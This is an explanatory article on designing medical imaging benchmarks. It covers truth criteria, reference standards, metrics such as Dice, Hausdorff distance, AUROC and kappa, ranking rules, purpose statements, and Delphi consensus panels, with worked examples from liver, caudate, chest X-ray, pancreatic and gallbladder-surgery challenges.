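# Choosing ground truth and metrics for medical imaging benchmarks

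## How a medical imaging benchmark scores an algorithm

A medical imaging benchmark consists of a fixed set of images, answers that its organisers take as correct, and a procedure for scoring how closely an algorithm's output matches those answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare algorithms that detect cancer on mammograms, outline organs on CT scans or line up scans from different machines. The most visible kind is the challenge, a competition in which every team's algorithm runs on the same test images and the organisers rank the results. One challenge can include several tasks, for example one for each organ. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) defines a task as a subproblem with its own ranking, if the organisers produce one.

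Later papers treat a competition's winner as the state of the art and compare new methods against it. A few entries have also led to clinical products. For example, *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) traces MammoScreen, a mammography program cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, to the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge.

### Origins

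For a long time researchers validated new methods on their own images, so nobody could fairly compare the results of two papers. West, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (1997) made the first known attempt to fix this in *Comparison and evaluation of retrospective intermodality brain image registration techniques*, which compared methods for registration, or lining up two scans of the same patient from different machines. The patients were undergoing neurosurgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and had markers implanted in bone, which gave the Vanderbilt group a reference alignment. The group erased all traces of the markers and sent the images over the internet to outside teams, who calculated their own alignments without seeing the reference.

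The group took the centre of a region in the MR image, mapped it into the CT or PET image with the marker-based alignment, and mapped it back with the outside team's alignment. The error is the distance between the point's starting and final positions. West and colleagues concluded that the methods could give satisfactory results much of the time, but that someone still had to check the images for large errors.

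Organisers in Japan had already run contests on segmenting, or outlining, the liver, but wider interest came with the first grand challenge at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing, in Brisbane on October 29, 2007. The journal version of the 2018 study, *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018), reports 150 challenges with 549 tasks by the end of 2016. Reinke and colleagues found 249 challenges with 458 tasks for the years 2018 to 2023. The median test set had grown from 20 cases to 102. Segmentation had fallen from 70% of tasks to 39%, while classification had risen from 10% to 21%. Grand Challenge, a website that hosts many of these competitions, listed 420 in late 2026.

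### One scan and its reference standard

The 2007 liver contest is a convenient example because its organisers wrote down the whole procedure beforehand. *3D Segmentation in the Clinic* (van Ginneken, Heimann and Styner, 2007) describes two tasks: outlining the liver on CT scans, and outlining the caudate nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, on MR scans. The organisers had 40 liver scans, most of them showing tumours, metastases or cysts. They gave teams 20 with outlines for training and 10 without outlines for testing. They kept the last 10 back until the day of the workshop and gave teams three hours to segment them. They did this because a team that has the test images for weeks can tune its algorithm to them, even by accident and without the correct outlines.

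Before anyone can score an algorithm on one of those scans, someone has to decide what counts as the liver. The rule for deciding this is called the truth criterion. The organisers' rule included all liver tissue and the tumours and vessels inside it. A vessel counted as inside if liver tissue completely surrounded it in the slice, and a separate provision covered the large veins where they enter the organ. Radiological experts then applied the rule slice by slice. They started with a tool that spreads outward over pixels of similar brightness, then cut away by hand whatever had leaked past the liver's edge. Their outlines are the reference standard.

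The patient's actual liver may differ from the reference standard. The slices lay 1 to 3 mm apart, so part of the organ's surface falls between them, and no one could remove the liver to check. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) treats the reference as an approximation of a ground truth that is typically unknown. In everyday use, though, "ground truth" usually means the reference standard, so readers of benchmark papers have to work out which meaning an author intends.

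The same distinction applies to yes-or-no questions. If the truth criterion is "cancer confirmed by biopsy", the reference standard is the list of positive and negative labels from the biopsies. A label can differ from the patient's actual condition, because a biopsy needle can miss a tumour.

Keeping the terms separate helps identify the source of a disagreement. The caudate training scans came from two Boston hospitals whose protocols differed on where the caudate ends and the neighbouring nucleus accumbens begins, and on how much of the caudate's thin tail to include. Two careful readers could therefore outline the caudate differently in the same brain without either making a mistake, because they were applying different truth criteria. A reader who knows the rule but lets the cursor slip introduces an error into the reference standard, which needs a different remedy.

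A benchmark can score some properties of an algorithm without a reference. Ten of the caudate test scans showed the same healthy 25-year-old woman, scanned twice at each of five sites within six weeks. Her brain had presumably not changed, so the organisers could check whether an algorithm returned the same volume each time, though this did not show whether the volume was correct. Human experts' volumes varied by 3.1% on average, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

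### From output to metric value

The algorithm's output depends on the task. In classification, it assigns a label to the whole image, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". In detection, it locates individual objects, such as lung nodules. In segmentation, it labels every pixel, or every voxel in a three-dimensional scan, to produce an outline. Reinke and colleagues point out that all three tasks are classification at different scales, which is why many of the same metrics are used in each. A metric here is any formula that computes a number from an output and a reference.

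**Classification.** Comparing the algorithm's labels with the reference gives four counts: true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN). The two basic metrics are

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the algorithm flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 mammograms show cancer, and an algorithm flags 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. A doctor looking at a flagged image will want to know how likely it is to show cancer. This is the positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), which here is 45/140, or 0.32. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested.

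Most algorithms output a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold tends to raise sensitivity and reduce specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number. The AUROC equals the probability that the algorithm scores a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every positive case scores above every negative one.

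Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. The two sets can come from an algorithm and the reference or from two readers, the clinicians or trained annotators who label the images. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Say two readers label 100 cases as follows.

| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative |
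|---|---|---|
| Reader A: positive | 10 | 5 |
| Reader A: negative | 5 | 80 |

The two readers agree on 90 of 100 cases, so p_o is 0.90. Each reader calls 15% of the cases positive and 85% negative. If they assigned labels independently at random at those rates, they would both say positive in 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of cases and both say negative in 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which makes p_e 0.745. Kappa is then 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. Much of the 90% agreement occurs because both readers call most cases negative. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

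**Detection.** The organisers first need a rule for what counts as a hit, such as a minimum overlap between the algorithm's box and the reference box. They can then calculate sensitivity as before. Benchmarks often report false positives per image instead of specificity, because there is usually no natural way to count the places where the algorithm correctly found nothing.

**Segmentation.** The standard metric is the Dice similarity coefficient, which 92% of the segmentation tasks up to 2016 used, by the count of Maier-Hein and colleagues. If A is the set of voxels in the reference and B the set in the algorithm's output,

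Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical outlines). If both outlines contain 1,000 voxels and share 900, Dice is 0.90. Intersection over union divides the shared voxels by all the voxels in either outline, which here gives 900/1,100, or 0.82. The two metrics always rank a pair of segmentations of the same case in the same order, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge how good a result is.

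The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart the two boundaries get at their worst. For every point on each boundary, find the nearest point on the other boundary; the Hausdorff distance is the largest of all these gaps, usually in millimetres:

HD = max { max over a of d(a, boundary of B), max over b of d(b, boundary of A) }

where a runs over the boundary of A and b over the boundary of B. The 95% variant, HD95, takes the 95th percentile of the gaps in place of the maximum, which discards the most extreme ones. If an outline stays within 2 mm of the reference everywhere except for one thin spike of 30 mm, the Hausdorff distance is 30 mm and HD95 is at most 2 mm, provided the spike makes up less than 5% of the boundary. Which of these numbers matters to a surgeon depends on what the outline is for, and metrics have other faults that bear on the choice.

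### From metric value to rank

Back to the liver scan. The 2007 organisers wanted one winner but had several popular metrics to choose from, some in percent and some in millimetres. van Ginneken and colleagues solved this by converting each metric into points, with a human as the yardstick. A perfect result earned 100 points. An error of the size typical of an independent human observer earned a fixed number X, which they set at 75 for the liver and 90 for the caudate. A straight line through these two values fixed the rest, with a floor at zero so that a few failed cases could not ruin a team's total:

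points = 100 − (100 − X) × (algorithm's error / human's error), or 0 if that is negative

The benchmark used five metrics. Volumetric overlap error is 1 minus intersection over union, and maximum surface distance is also called the Hausdorff distance. The table gives the metric values for human segmentations of both organs and the points that a hypothetical liver segmentation would earn.

| Metric | Human error, caudate (90 points) | Human error, liver (75 points) | Made-up liver result | Its points |
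|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volumetric overlap error | 15.8% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 68.75 |
| Relative volume difference | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 75 |
| Average surface distance | 0.27 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.2 mm | 70 |
| Root mean square surface distance | 0.56 mm | 1.8 mm | 2.7 mm | 62.5 |
| Maximum surface distance | 3.4 mm | 19 mm | 38 mm | 50 |

The five values average to 65.25, which is the algorithm's score for this scan. The algorithm's total is its average score over all the scans, and algorithms are ranked by their totals. SLIVER07's *MICCAI 2007 Grand Challenge Results* lists totals from 4.58 to 74.67 for the live contest. The top system was interactive, meaning that a person helped it. The best fully automatic system scored 68.03 and came fifth.

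Whether the best system nearly matched a human depends on which human it was compared with. For the liver, this was a medical student who had never segmented a liver before and had no experience with the experts' protocol. For the caudate, it was a group of experienced operators trained in the protocol. The organisers acknowledged this difference and warned that 90 points on the caudate might be harder to reach than 75 on the liver.

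The later results fit the warning. A caudate algorithm loses 10 points for each multiple of the human error, while a liver algorithm loses 25. The best entry on the caudate leaderboard, CAUSE07's *Results*, has 79.16 points, which means its errors average at least 2.1 times those of the trained operators. The liver score of 68.03 is lower, but it corresponds to errors averaging at least 1.3 times the student's.

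The straight line also gives points to an outline that misses the caudate entirely, even though the organisers chose X so that a segmentation that looked like a complete failure would score zero. The score reaches zero at four times the human error for the liver and at ten times for the caudate. But ten times the human overlap error for the caudate is 158%, and overlap error cannot exceed 100%. An outline that misses the caudate therefore still gets about 37 points on that metric, and at least 7 overall.

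The 2007 contest averaged each algorithm's results across scans, then ranked the algorithms. Organisers can instead rank the algorithms on each scan, then average the ranks. The two procedures can produce different orders from the same metric values. Changing the metric or the reader can also change the order.

To measure how much two orders differ, statisticians use Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of algorithms and checks whether both rankings place the same one ahead. With n algorithms and no ties,

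tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four algorithms form six pairs, so swapping first and second place leaves five pairs in agreement and reverses one, for a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Swapping third and fourth place also gives 0.67, although only the first swap changes the winner.

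## Stating the clinical problem the benchmark stands for

When two rankings of the same algorithms disagree, readers need to know what the benchmark is for to decide which one to trust. Mendrik and Aylward (2021), in *A Framework for Challenge Design*, ask organisers to define that purpose before they choose images, labels or metrics. They treat a challenge as a research study of algorithms and take their rules from study design in fields such as education research.

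### From the problem to the ranking

Organisers who follow the framework first describe the problem, for example segmenting brain tissue on MR scans, and the factors that might affect how well an algorithm handles it. These include the scanner settings, the patient's age, the labelling protocol and the people who apply it. The organisers then write a purpose statement, which defines the part of the problem the challenge covers, and one or more research questions. They choose the data, the truth criteria and the metrics only after these are written. Next, they label the cases and divide them into training and test sets. They set the ranking rule last, and it should reflect the purpose statement.

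Suppose a hospital wants software to sort its emergency chest X-rays. "Detecting abnormalities on chest X-rays" is too broad a problem to test. A purpose statement might be "to find software that moves X-rays showing untreated collapsed lungs to the front of the reading queue in adult emergency departments". The research question could be which algorithms miss fewer than 2% of those cases while flagging at most one X-ray in ten. An organiser who has written this down has grounds to reject a dataset of outpatients, or labels that don't distinguish treated from untreated cases.

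Mendrik and Aylward describe the problem as a space with three axes (data, truth and metrics), each standing for many variables, and a challenge as a sample from that space. Researchers routinely ask whether the patients in a study resemble those outside it, and this framework extends the question to the truth criterion and the metrics. Organisers could draw X-rays at random from every emergency department in a country and still miss the problem if their labels record whether a film is abnormal but doctors need to know whether it is urgent.

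### Insight and deployment challenges

Mendrik and Aylward (2018), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, divided challenges into two types. One type, the deployment challenge, tests whether any algorithm solves the problem. It needs a large enough random sample of the relevant patients, and a truth criterion and metrics that represent the problem. The organisers also hold back a separate set of cases for a final hypothesis test.

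Organisers run an insight challenge to explore how algorithms behave with a particular choice of data, truth criterion and metrics. They can deliberately pick cases, such as extreme pathology or scans from as many machines as possible. The ranking is then a rough estimate of relative performance, and most of the value comes from analysing the results afterwards. For example, they might look at what the top quarter of the algorithms have in common.

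Mendrik and Aylward call insight challenges "qualitative" because their numerical results describe the test cases and can't be generalised to other patients. A challenge falls into this class if its images were not randomly selected, its labels are uncertain, or its metrics are indirect. They consider most medical imaging challenges so far to be insight challenges. If so, a paper that cites a challenge winner as the best available method for patients in general usually claims more than the design supports.

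### Practical significance

A difference between two algorithms is statistically significant if chance would rarely produce it, and practically significant if it would change a decision. Mendrik and Aylward give the example of an algorithm that outlines tumours slightly better than another. With enough cases the improvement will be statistically significant, but it may be too small to let doctors shrink the margin of tissue they irradiate around the tumour.

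One way to measure practical significance is with a scoring-guide scale, which converts an error into its clinical consequence. For example, radiotherapy researchers could use past cases or expert judgement to link millimetres of alignment error to the probability that the tumour returns. They could then report that recurrences would rise by 10% if a clinic used method Y. This result is easy to understand, but researchers have to establish the link between millimetres and recurrences first.

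The other way is to compare the algorithm with a reference group, such as novice or expert clinicians, much as the 2007 liver contest did with its medical student. The result again depends on the group. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) compared an AI system with 62 radiologists who read 400 prostate scans for the study. The AI did better, with an AUROC of 0.91 against the radiologists' 0.86. On the full set of 1,000 test scans, the researchers compared it with the readings hospitals had made during routine care, when radiologists had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. The AI roughly matched those readings, with a specificity of 68.9% against 69.0% at the same sensitivity of 96.1%. An organiser whose purpose statement is about replacing or assisting routine readings should use the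 routine comparison.

### What a few wrong labels cost

Organisers tend to collect more cases to distinguish two algorithms that perform similarly, but Mendrik and Aylward warn that this stops helping once the weak point is the labels, the metric or the way the cases were sampled. They call this condition data saturation and illustrate it with a small simulation.

In one simulation study, researchers invented two patient populations that differ on a single feature, whose values in each population follow a mixture of three bell curves. In each of 200 runs, they drew 200 training and 200 test cases and set a threshold that gave a 10% false positive rate on the training cases. In the undisturbed populations, a threshold with that false positive rate finds 93% of the positive cases. From the spread of results across runs, they calculated the smallest difference between two classifiers that a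 t-test would detect 95% of the time at a significance level of 0.01.

With clean data, 200 cases were enough to detect a difference of 0.04. When 2% of the training cases had the wrong label, detecting the same difference took about 500 cases. When 2% noise was added to the training cases instead, it took more than 700.

These numbers can't be applied directly to real benchmarks, because the simulation has one feature and two classes, while an imaging algorithm works with thousands of pixels. Mendrik and Aylward expect the problem to get worse as the number of features grows, but they didn't test that. They also altered the training labels, so the simulation mainly shows how bad labels damage a classifier. An organiser has at least as much reason to worry about wrong labels in the test set, which can penalise an algorithm for correct answers. Still, a 2% error rate, which is low for human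 readers on many tasks, more than doubled the number of cases needed in the simulation.

### The same chest X-rays for three purposes

Suppose a man has a pneumothorax, meaning air has escaped into the space between his lung and chest wall and the lung has partly collapsed. Doctors insert a drain, and the next morning's X-ray shows the drain in place and a smaller pocket of air. The correct label for that X-ray depends on what the benchmark is for.

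| Purpose | Question | Correct answer for this film | Costly error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Does someone need to read this now? | No, it can wait | Leaving an untreated pneumothorax in the queue |
| Diagnosis | What does the film show? | Pneumothorax | Missing a finding or naming the wrong one |
| Change over time | How does it compare with the last film? | Improved | Calling a growing pneumothorax stable |

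**Triage.** The software in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* sorts chest X-rays into four levels of urgency. Pneumothorax is critical, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung is urgent, and fibrosis is non-urgent. Mistaking the fluid for an enlarged heart would be an error in a diagnostic benchmark but not in one that uses these levels as ground truth, because both findings are urgent. The levels depend only on the finding, so the man with the drain would go to the front of the queue even though his doctors have already treated his pneumothorax.

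This matters because treated patients can dominate a dataset. In a set of X-rays where most pneumothorax cases had chest drains, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found much worse performance on the cases without them. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites earlier work on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of chest X-rays, that reported an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) found the same weakness in newer, large pretrained models when only a simple classifier was trained on top of them. None did better than random guessing on small pneumothoraces without a drain, while most did well when a drain was visible. Fine-tuning the whole models improved the results.

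A benchmark that ignores chest drains can pick the wrong algorithm for triage. Suppose a test set has 100 pneumothoraces, 80 with drains and 20 without. Algorithm A finds 78 of the treated cases and 8 of the untreated ones, for a sensitivity of 86%. Algorithm B finds 64 and 18, for a sensitivity of 82%. If both raise the same number of false alarms, the benchmark ranks A higher, even though B finds more than twice as many of the patients who still need treatment.

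When a benchmark stands for diagnosis, the organisers want to know what is really in the chest, and a CT scan shows more than an X-ray. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* used CT as the reference for eight findings in 920 emergency patients. The researchers excluded patients whose CT came more than four hours after the X-ray, and patients who had treatment in between, since the chest might have changed. This is a sensible reference, but it excludes patients without a usable CT, and doctors presumably order CTs for the patients who worry them. About 75% of those included had at least one of the eight findings. To represent everyone who gets an emergency X-ray, an organiser would need another way to establish the truth for patients without a usable CT.

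A benchmark that tests change over time needs pairs of films, because the correct answer depends on the previous film. *CheXTemporal* (Prakash, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had radiologists compare pairs of chest X-rays and label each finding as new, worse, stable, improved or resolved. When a second radiologist independently labelled a sample of cases, the two agreed exactly on 54.8% of those with a single label (kappa 0.339). In 78% of the disagreements, one chose "stable" and the other chose some kind of change. The purpose statement for a benchmark like this should therefore specify how much change is enough to matter. It should also specify whether the label applies to the whole film or to one region, because in 251 cases the same finding was developing differently in different parts of the chest.

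US device regulations, published online in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), also separate software by use. Makers of triage software must show that it triages effectively, for example by shortening the time until a clinician reviews an urgent image. Makers of software that helps characterise suspicious lesions must show that it improves the performance of the doctors who use it. For one class of software that takes measurements from images, the acceptable measures include error metrics, Dice and the Hausdorff distance.

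Even a good triage benchmark may be a poor measure of whether patients benefit. In the LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, researchers switched AI prioritisation on or off at random by day for 93,326 chest X-rays requested in primary care. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation. Moving an X-ray up the queue makes little difference if the patient then waits weeks for the next appointment, though the trial can't show whether prioritisation would help in an emergency department.

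### Whether anyone can prove representativeness

The framework requires a deployment challenge to be representative on all three axes, but gives no procedure for proving this. The data axis is the easiest, since organisers can define a population and sample from it at random. *BIAS*, a reporting guideline for challenges (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), makes the result easier to check by asking organisers to describe the target cohort (the patients on whom doctors would use the algorithm) separately from the challenge cohort (the people in the dataset). Organisers should also state an assessment aim, such as finding the most sensitive lesion detector, and explain how the metrics and ranking rule match it. From 2020, the MICCAI conference required accepted challenges to publish their designs in advance, so readers can see whether the aim changed later.

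Many organisers leave out the information required for such a check. Reinke and colleagues found no description of the study population in 41% of tasks and no case selection criteria in 49%. The median task used data from a single centre.

Truth criteria and metrics can't be randomly sampled from a population, so whether a benchmark's choices are representative has to be a judgement. Mendrik and Aylward suggest using analysis of variance to estimate how much of the difference in results comes from factors such as patients, readers and scanners. This works only for factors that vary within the benchmark, so if every image comes from one hospital, the analysis can't estimate the effect of changing hospitals.

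Their main answer is to run several insight challenges first, and then have clinical and technical experts discuss the results until they agree on a truth criterion and metrics. This is reasonable, because an insight challenge can reveal that drains matter, and the organisers of the deployment challenge can then include enough untreated patients and score them separately. But repeating this only removes known faults, and experts who agree may all have overlooked the same thing.

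PANORAMA, a challenge on detecting pancreatic cancer on CT, shows that a careful study can still leave clinical questions open. The resulting paper, *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025), fixed its hypothesis in advance, used tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up as the reference, and tested the AI on patients whose scans the developers had never seen. In a subset of 391 patients, the AI had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.88 for 68 radiologists. Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* that 37% of those patients had cancer, compared with about 1.56% in groups under surveillance because of family history. Only 6% of the tumours were at the earliest stage, and the radiologists had no patient histories.

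Because of this difference in prevalence, a positive result from the AI is much less likely to be correct in the surveillance group than in the study group. Hunsaker and colleagues cite a specificity of 84.6% for the AI. Even if it caught every cancer, at most 79% of its positive results would be correct in the study group, and at most 9% in the surveillance group. The 37% prevalence in the study group is reasonable for comparing an AI with radiologists on the same scans, because that comparison needs plenty of cancers and the AUROC doesn't depend on how common they are. But the result doesn't show that the AI is ready for screening, which would require a study with a different sample.

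The missing step is to check construct validity, psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) proposes using real clinical data to do this for language model benchmarks. The organiser of an imaging benchmark could similarly check whether the top-ranked algorithms also do best in a hospital. That would be stronger evidence than expert agreement alone, but someone would still have to decide what "best" means in the hospital and whose labels to judge it by.

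People therefore still have to make the judgement, even where later tools such as the problem fingerprint, a structured description of the task, help them choose metrics. Mendrik and Aylward recommend teams that include clinicians, statisticians and software engineers. They don't say how many of each to invite, what level of agreement is enough, or what to do if the clinicians outvote the statisticians.

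## Reaching agreement among clinicians, engineers and statisticians

The people who build a benchmark need two kinds of agreement. Before anyone labels a case, they have to agree on definitions and metrics for the whole benchmark, such as what counts as a pneumothorax and how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm. People from a single profession rarely have all the knowledge these decisions require. Later, the readers have to agree on each case's label, or the organisers need a rule for combining labels that differ. Two radiologists can accept the same definition of a small pneumothorax and still disagree about a particular film.

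### What goes wrong when a group is missing

Clinicians know which decision follows from an algorithm's output and the consequences of each error. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) describes how a brain tumour algorithm could score well on a popular metric and still miss small, clinically important tumours every time. Suppose a patient has one tumour of 9,700 voxels and three of 100 voxels each. An algorithm that outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the others has a sensitivity of 97% if the organisers count voxels, but 25% if they count tumours. An engineer who doesn't know that the small tumours matter clinically may see nothing wrong with using the first figure.

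Clinicians can also ask for a metric that is too simple. Reinke and colleagues note that they often prefer plain measures, such as liver volume, to counts of correct boundary pixels. Volume may be enough for a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has enough liver to survive an operation. But two outlines can have the same volume and barely overlap, so a surgeon planning where to cut needs a metric that accounts for location. The engineer can point this out, and the clinician can then say which decision the benchmark is for.

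Clinicians who read the images know what they show. In surgical video, for example, an annotator often has to infer the surgeon's intent from what is visible, and *Surgical data science* gives this as a reason why labelling guides are hard to write. If organisers ask for the exact second at which a surgeon begins a step without checking with these clinicians, annotators will supply one for every video, and an algorithm may lose points for being three seconds late even when no one could have said exactly when the step began.

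Statisticians know what conclusions a sample can support. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a common mistake, which is to treat all images as independent when some patients contributed many more than others. For illustration, suppose one patient supplied 60 images with a Dice score of 0.90, and four others supplied 10 images each with a score of 0.60. The average over patients is 0.66, but the average over images is 0.78 because most of the images came from the first patient.

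Engineers know what the scoring code does and how a team could exploit it. For example, if the code skips cases for which an algorithm returns no output, developers can raise their score by returning nothing for hard cases. An algorithm that scores 0.90 on 80 easy cases and 0.40 on 20 hard ones averages 0.80, but it would average 0.90 if it returned nothing for the hard ones. Engineers are also more likely to notice when a familiar metric name is used for a different formula. Reinke and colleagues trace one such error to a 2018 competition on outlining cells. Its organisers introduced a "mean average precision" in which "precision" was intersection over union, and several influential papers then copied the name.

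Patients know which outcomes they would accept to avoid others. If one prostate cancer algorithm finds 95 of 100 cancers and leads to 300 unnecessary biopsies, while another finds 90 and leads to 150, choosing the first means accepting 30 more unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer found. Organisers who pick a metric without asking patients still decide how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to find one more cancer, perhaps without noticing.

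Many organisers don't appear to have had this discussion. Reinke and colleagues (2025) found that across 138 competitions from 2018 to 2022, organisers justified their metrics by common practice in 24% of cases and gave no justification in more than half.

### How a Delphi process works

Even when all these people meet, they can end up deferring to the professor who spoke first. The Delphi process, which Bernice Brown described in a 1968 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, replaces much of the discussion with questionnaires that panel members answer separately. A coordinator summarises the answers and the reasons behind them, sends the summary to everyone, and asks again. The panel accepts a proposal when agreement passes a threshold, which the panel should set beforehand. Medical researchers often use the method to write guidelines where the evidence is limited or conflicting.

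For example, a panel of 12 might vote on whether a pneumothorax benchmark should report results separately for patients without chest drains. In the first round, seven agree (58%). The coordinator circulates everyone's reasons without names, including an emergency doctor's comment that patients with drains are already being treated and don't need priority. In the second round, ten agree (83%), which passes the 75% threshold. The coordinator publishes the two remaining objections with the decision.

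Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, used a much longer version to develop a framework that recommends metrics from a description of the task. The work took about two and a half years, with five workshops and nine surveys before the final vote. A core team wrote the surveys and analysed the answers, but didn't fill them in. The process had six stages:

1. Before a workshop in December 2020, members answered a survey about cases in which metrics had failed. The workshop discussed the scope, and three more surveys produced a shared terminology, a shortlist of metrics and a first list of the task properties that should affect the choice.
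2. In June 2021, the consortium formed five expert groups. Three drafted recommendations for different types of task, one made sure that the drafts met the needs of clinicians and other users, and one handled wider problems such as ranking and bias. The group leaders discussed their preliminary results with the core team in October.
3. The core team merged the drafts into decision trees, which it presented at a workshop in January 2022.
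4. Members and their own research teams tried out the trees and reported problems in a survey. The core team presented a full draft in March.
5. In June and July, the core team asked for public comments through mailing lists and social media. 186 researchers responded, 82 of them with written comments. The consortium invited seven of the respondents to join and set up a new group on calibration, which concerns whether predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.
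6. Members voted on the ten core parts of the framework, each of which needed more than 75% agreement. Nine passed in the first round with at most 7% against. The part on calibration needed two rounds of revisions, after which one member still disagreed.

Unlike in the simple version, the expert groups could reach their recommendations however they liked, so they made many of the choices in meetings before the whole panel voted. A vote of 93% in favour therefore shows that members accepted a proposal, not that they would have arrived at it separately.

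The organiser of a single challenge needs less than two and a half years, because many of the decisions are narrower and the panel can start from an existing framework. The panel could answer one questionnaire about which errors matter, a second about draft definitions and metrics, and a third after readers have tried the definitions on real cases.

### Who was on the panel

The Metrics Reloaded consortium began with 30 experts in biomedical image analysis from 25 institutions. They came from three initiatives that already worked on challenges and evaluation. The consortium then added people to cover more fields, including statistics, epidemiology and medicine, and grew to 73 members from 65 institutions in 18 countries.

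Two breakdowns of the members' backgrounds have been published. The 2023 paper on pitfalls by Reinke and colleagues gives 60% technical and 6% clinical members for the panel that collected ways in which metrics can fail, in a separate Delphi process with many of the same members. Maier-Hein and colleagues give slightly different figures for the final panel, which voted on which metrics to recommend.

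| | Panel on metric pitfalls | Final Metrics Reloaded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 70 | 73 |
| Technical background | 60% | 66% |
| Clinical background | 6% | 7% |
| Biological background | 3% | 3% |
| Mixed background | 23% | 24% |
| Professors | 50% | 52% |

The figures for the pitfalls panel are less reliable. The percentages for members' backgrounds add up to only 92%, compared with 100% for the final panel, and the main text of the paper gives 62 members instead of 70.

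Clinicians were a small minority on either count. About five of the 73 members (7%) were clinicians, while about 48 had a technical background. Some members with mixed backgrounds presumably knew clinical work well, but even if all of them did, technical members outnumbered everyone else by almost two to one. Maier-Hein and colleagues mention no patients in their list of members' expertise.

This balance is easier to defend for a general framework than for a single benchmark. Many of the consortium's questions were mathematical, such as how a metric behaves when one class is rare, and the framework leaves users to decide which errors matter. A panel for a pneumothorax benchmark must make that decision itself, so it needs a larger share of people who treat the condition.

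### Surgeons agree on a safe view

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery that lead to it. Most injuries to the bile duct happen because the surgeon has mistaken one structure for another. Surgeons therefore try to reach the Critical View of Safety (CVS) before they place the first clip. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, give its three criteria:

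- The surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area that contains the duct and artery.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the cystic plate, the tissue that attaches it to the liver.
- Two structures, and no more than two, enter the gallbladder.

Several labs had built AI systems to recognise the critical view of safety (CVS) on video. But the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) concluded that no one could compare these systems, because each lab had its own ground truth, often from a few annotators or from non-experts. Between 2019 and 2021, SAGES planned a challenge, partly to standardise how people define and recognise the CVS.

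SAGES also ran a Delphi process on video annotation, with participants from hospitals, universities and industry. The resulting 2021 recommendations covered how to divide a video of any operation into segments. *A Standardized Temporal Segmentation Framework and Annotation Resource Library in Robotic Surgery* points out that they didn't address specific clinical uses. For example, they didn't explain how to judge whether a particular gallbladder was safe to clip.

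Annotators needed a definition specific to the operation. Surgeons had published the three criteria years earlier, and researchers had since turned them into a protocol with checklists and examples. The challenge then tested whether people could apply such a protocol. *MOSaiC* (2023), which presents the software used for the labelling, describes an "annotation school" in which candidates assessed a set of videos. They had to reach a minimum level of agreement with other raters before they could label videos on their own.

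*The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents the 2024 competition, which gathered 1,000 videos from 24 countries, as a global benchmark. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video. By the challenge's majority rule, 495 of the 700 training videos failed to show the critical view of safety (CVS). Xiang and colleagues found that in 135 of those 495 videos (27%), one of the three experts thought all the criteria had been met.

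Even with a published definition, a protocol and training, plenty of disagreement remained. This is to be expected, since "cleared" is a matter of degree and a camera may not show the whole area. We can't tell from the figure whether the preparation reduced disagreement, because nobody labelled the same videos without it. Organisers should still expect to need several readers per case after they have settled their definitions.

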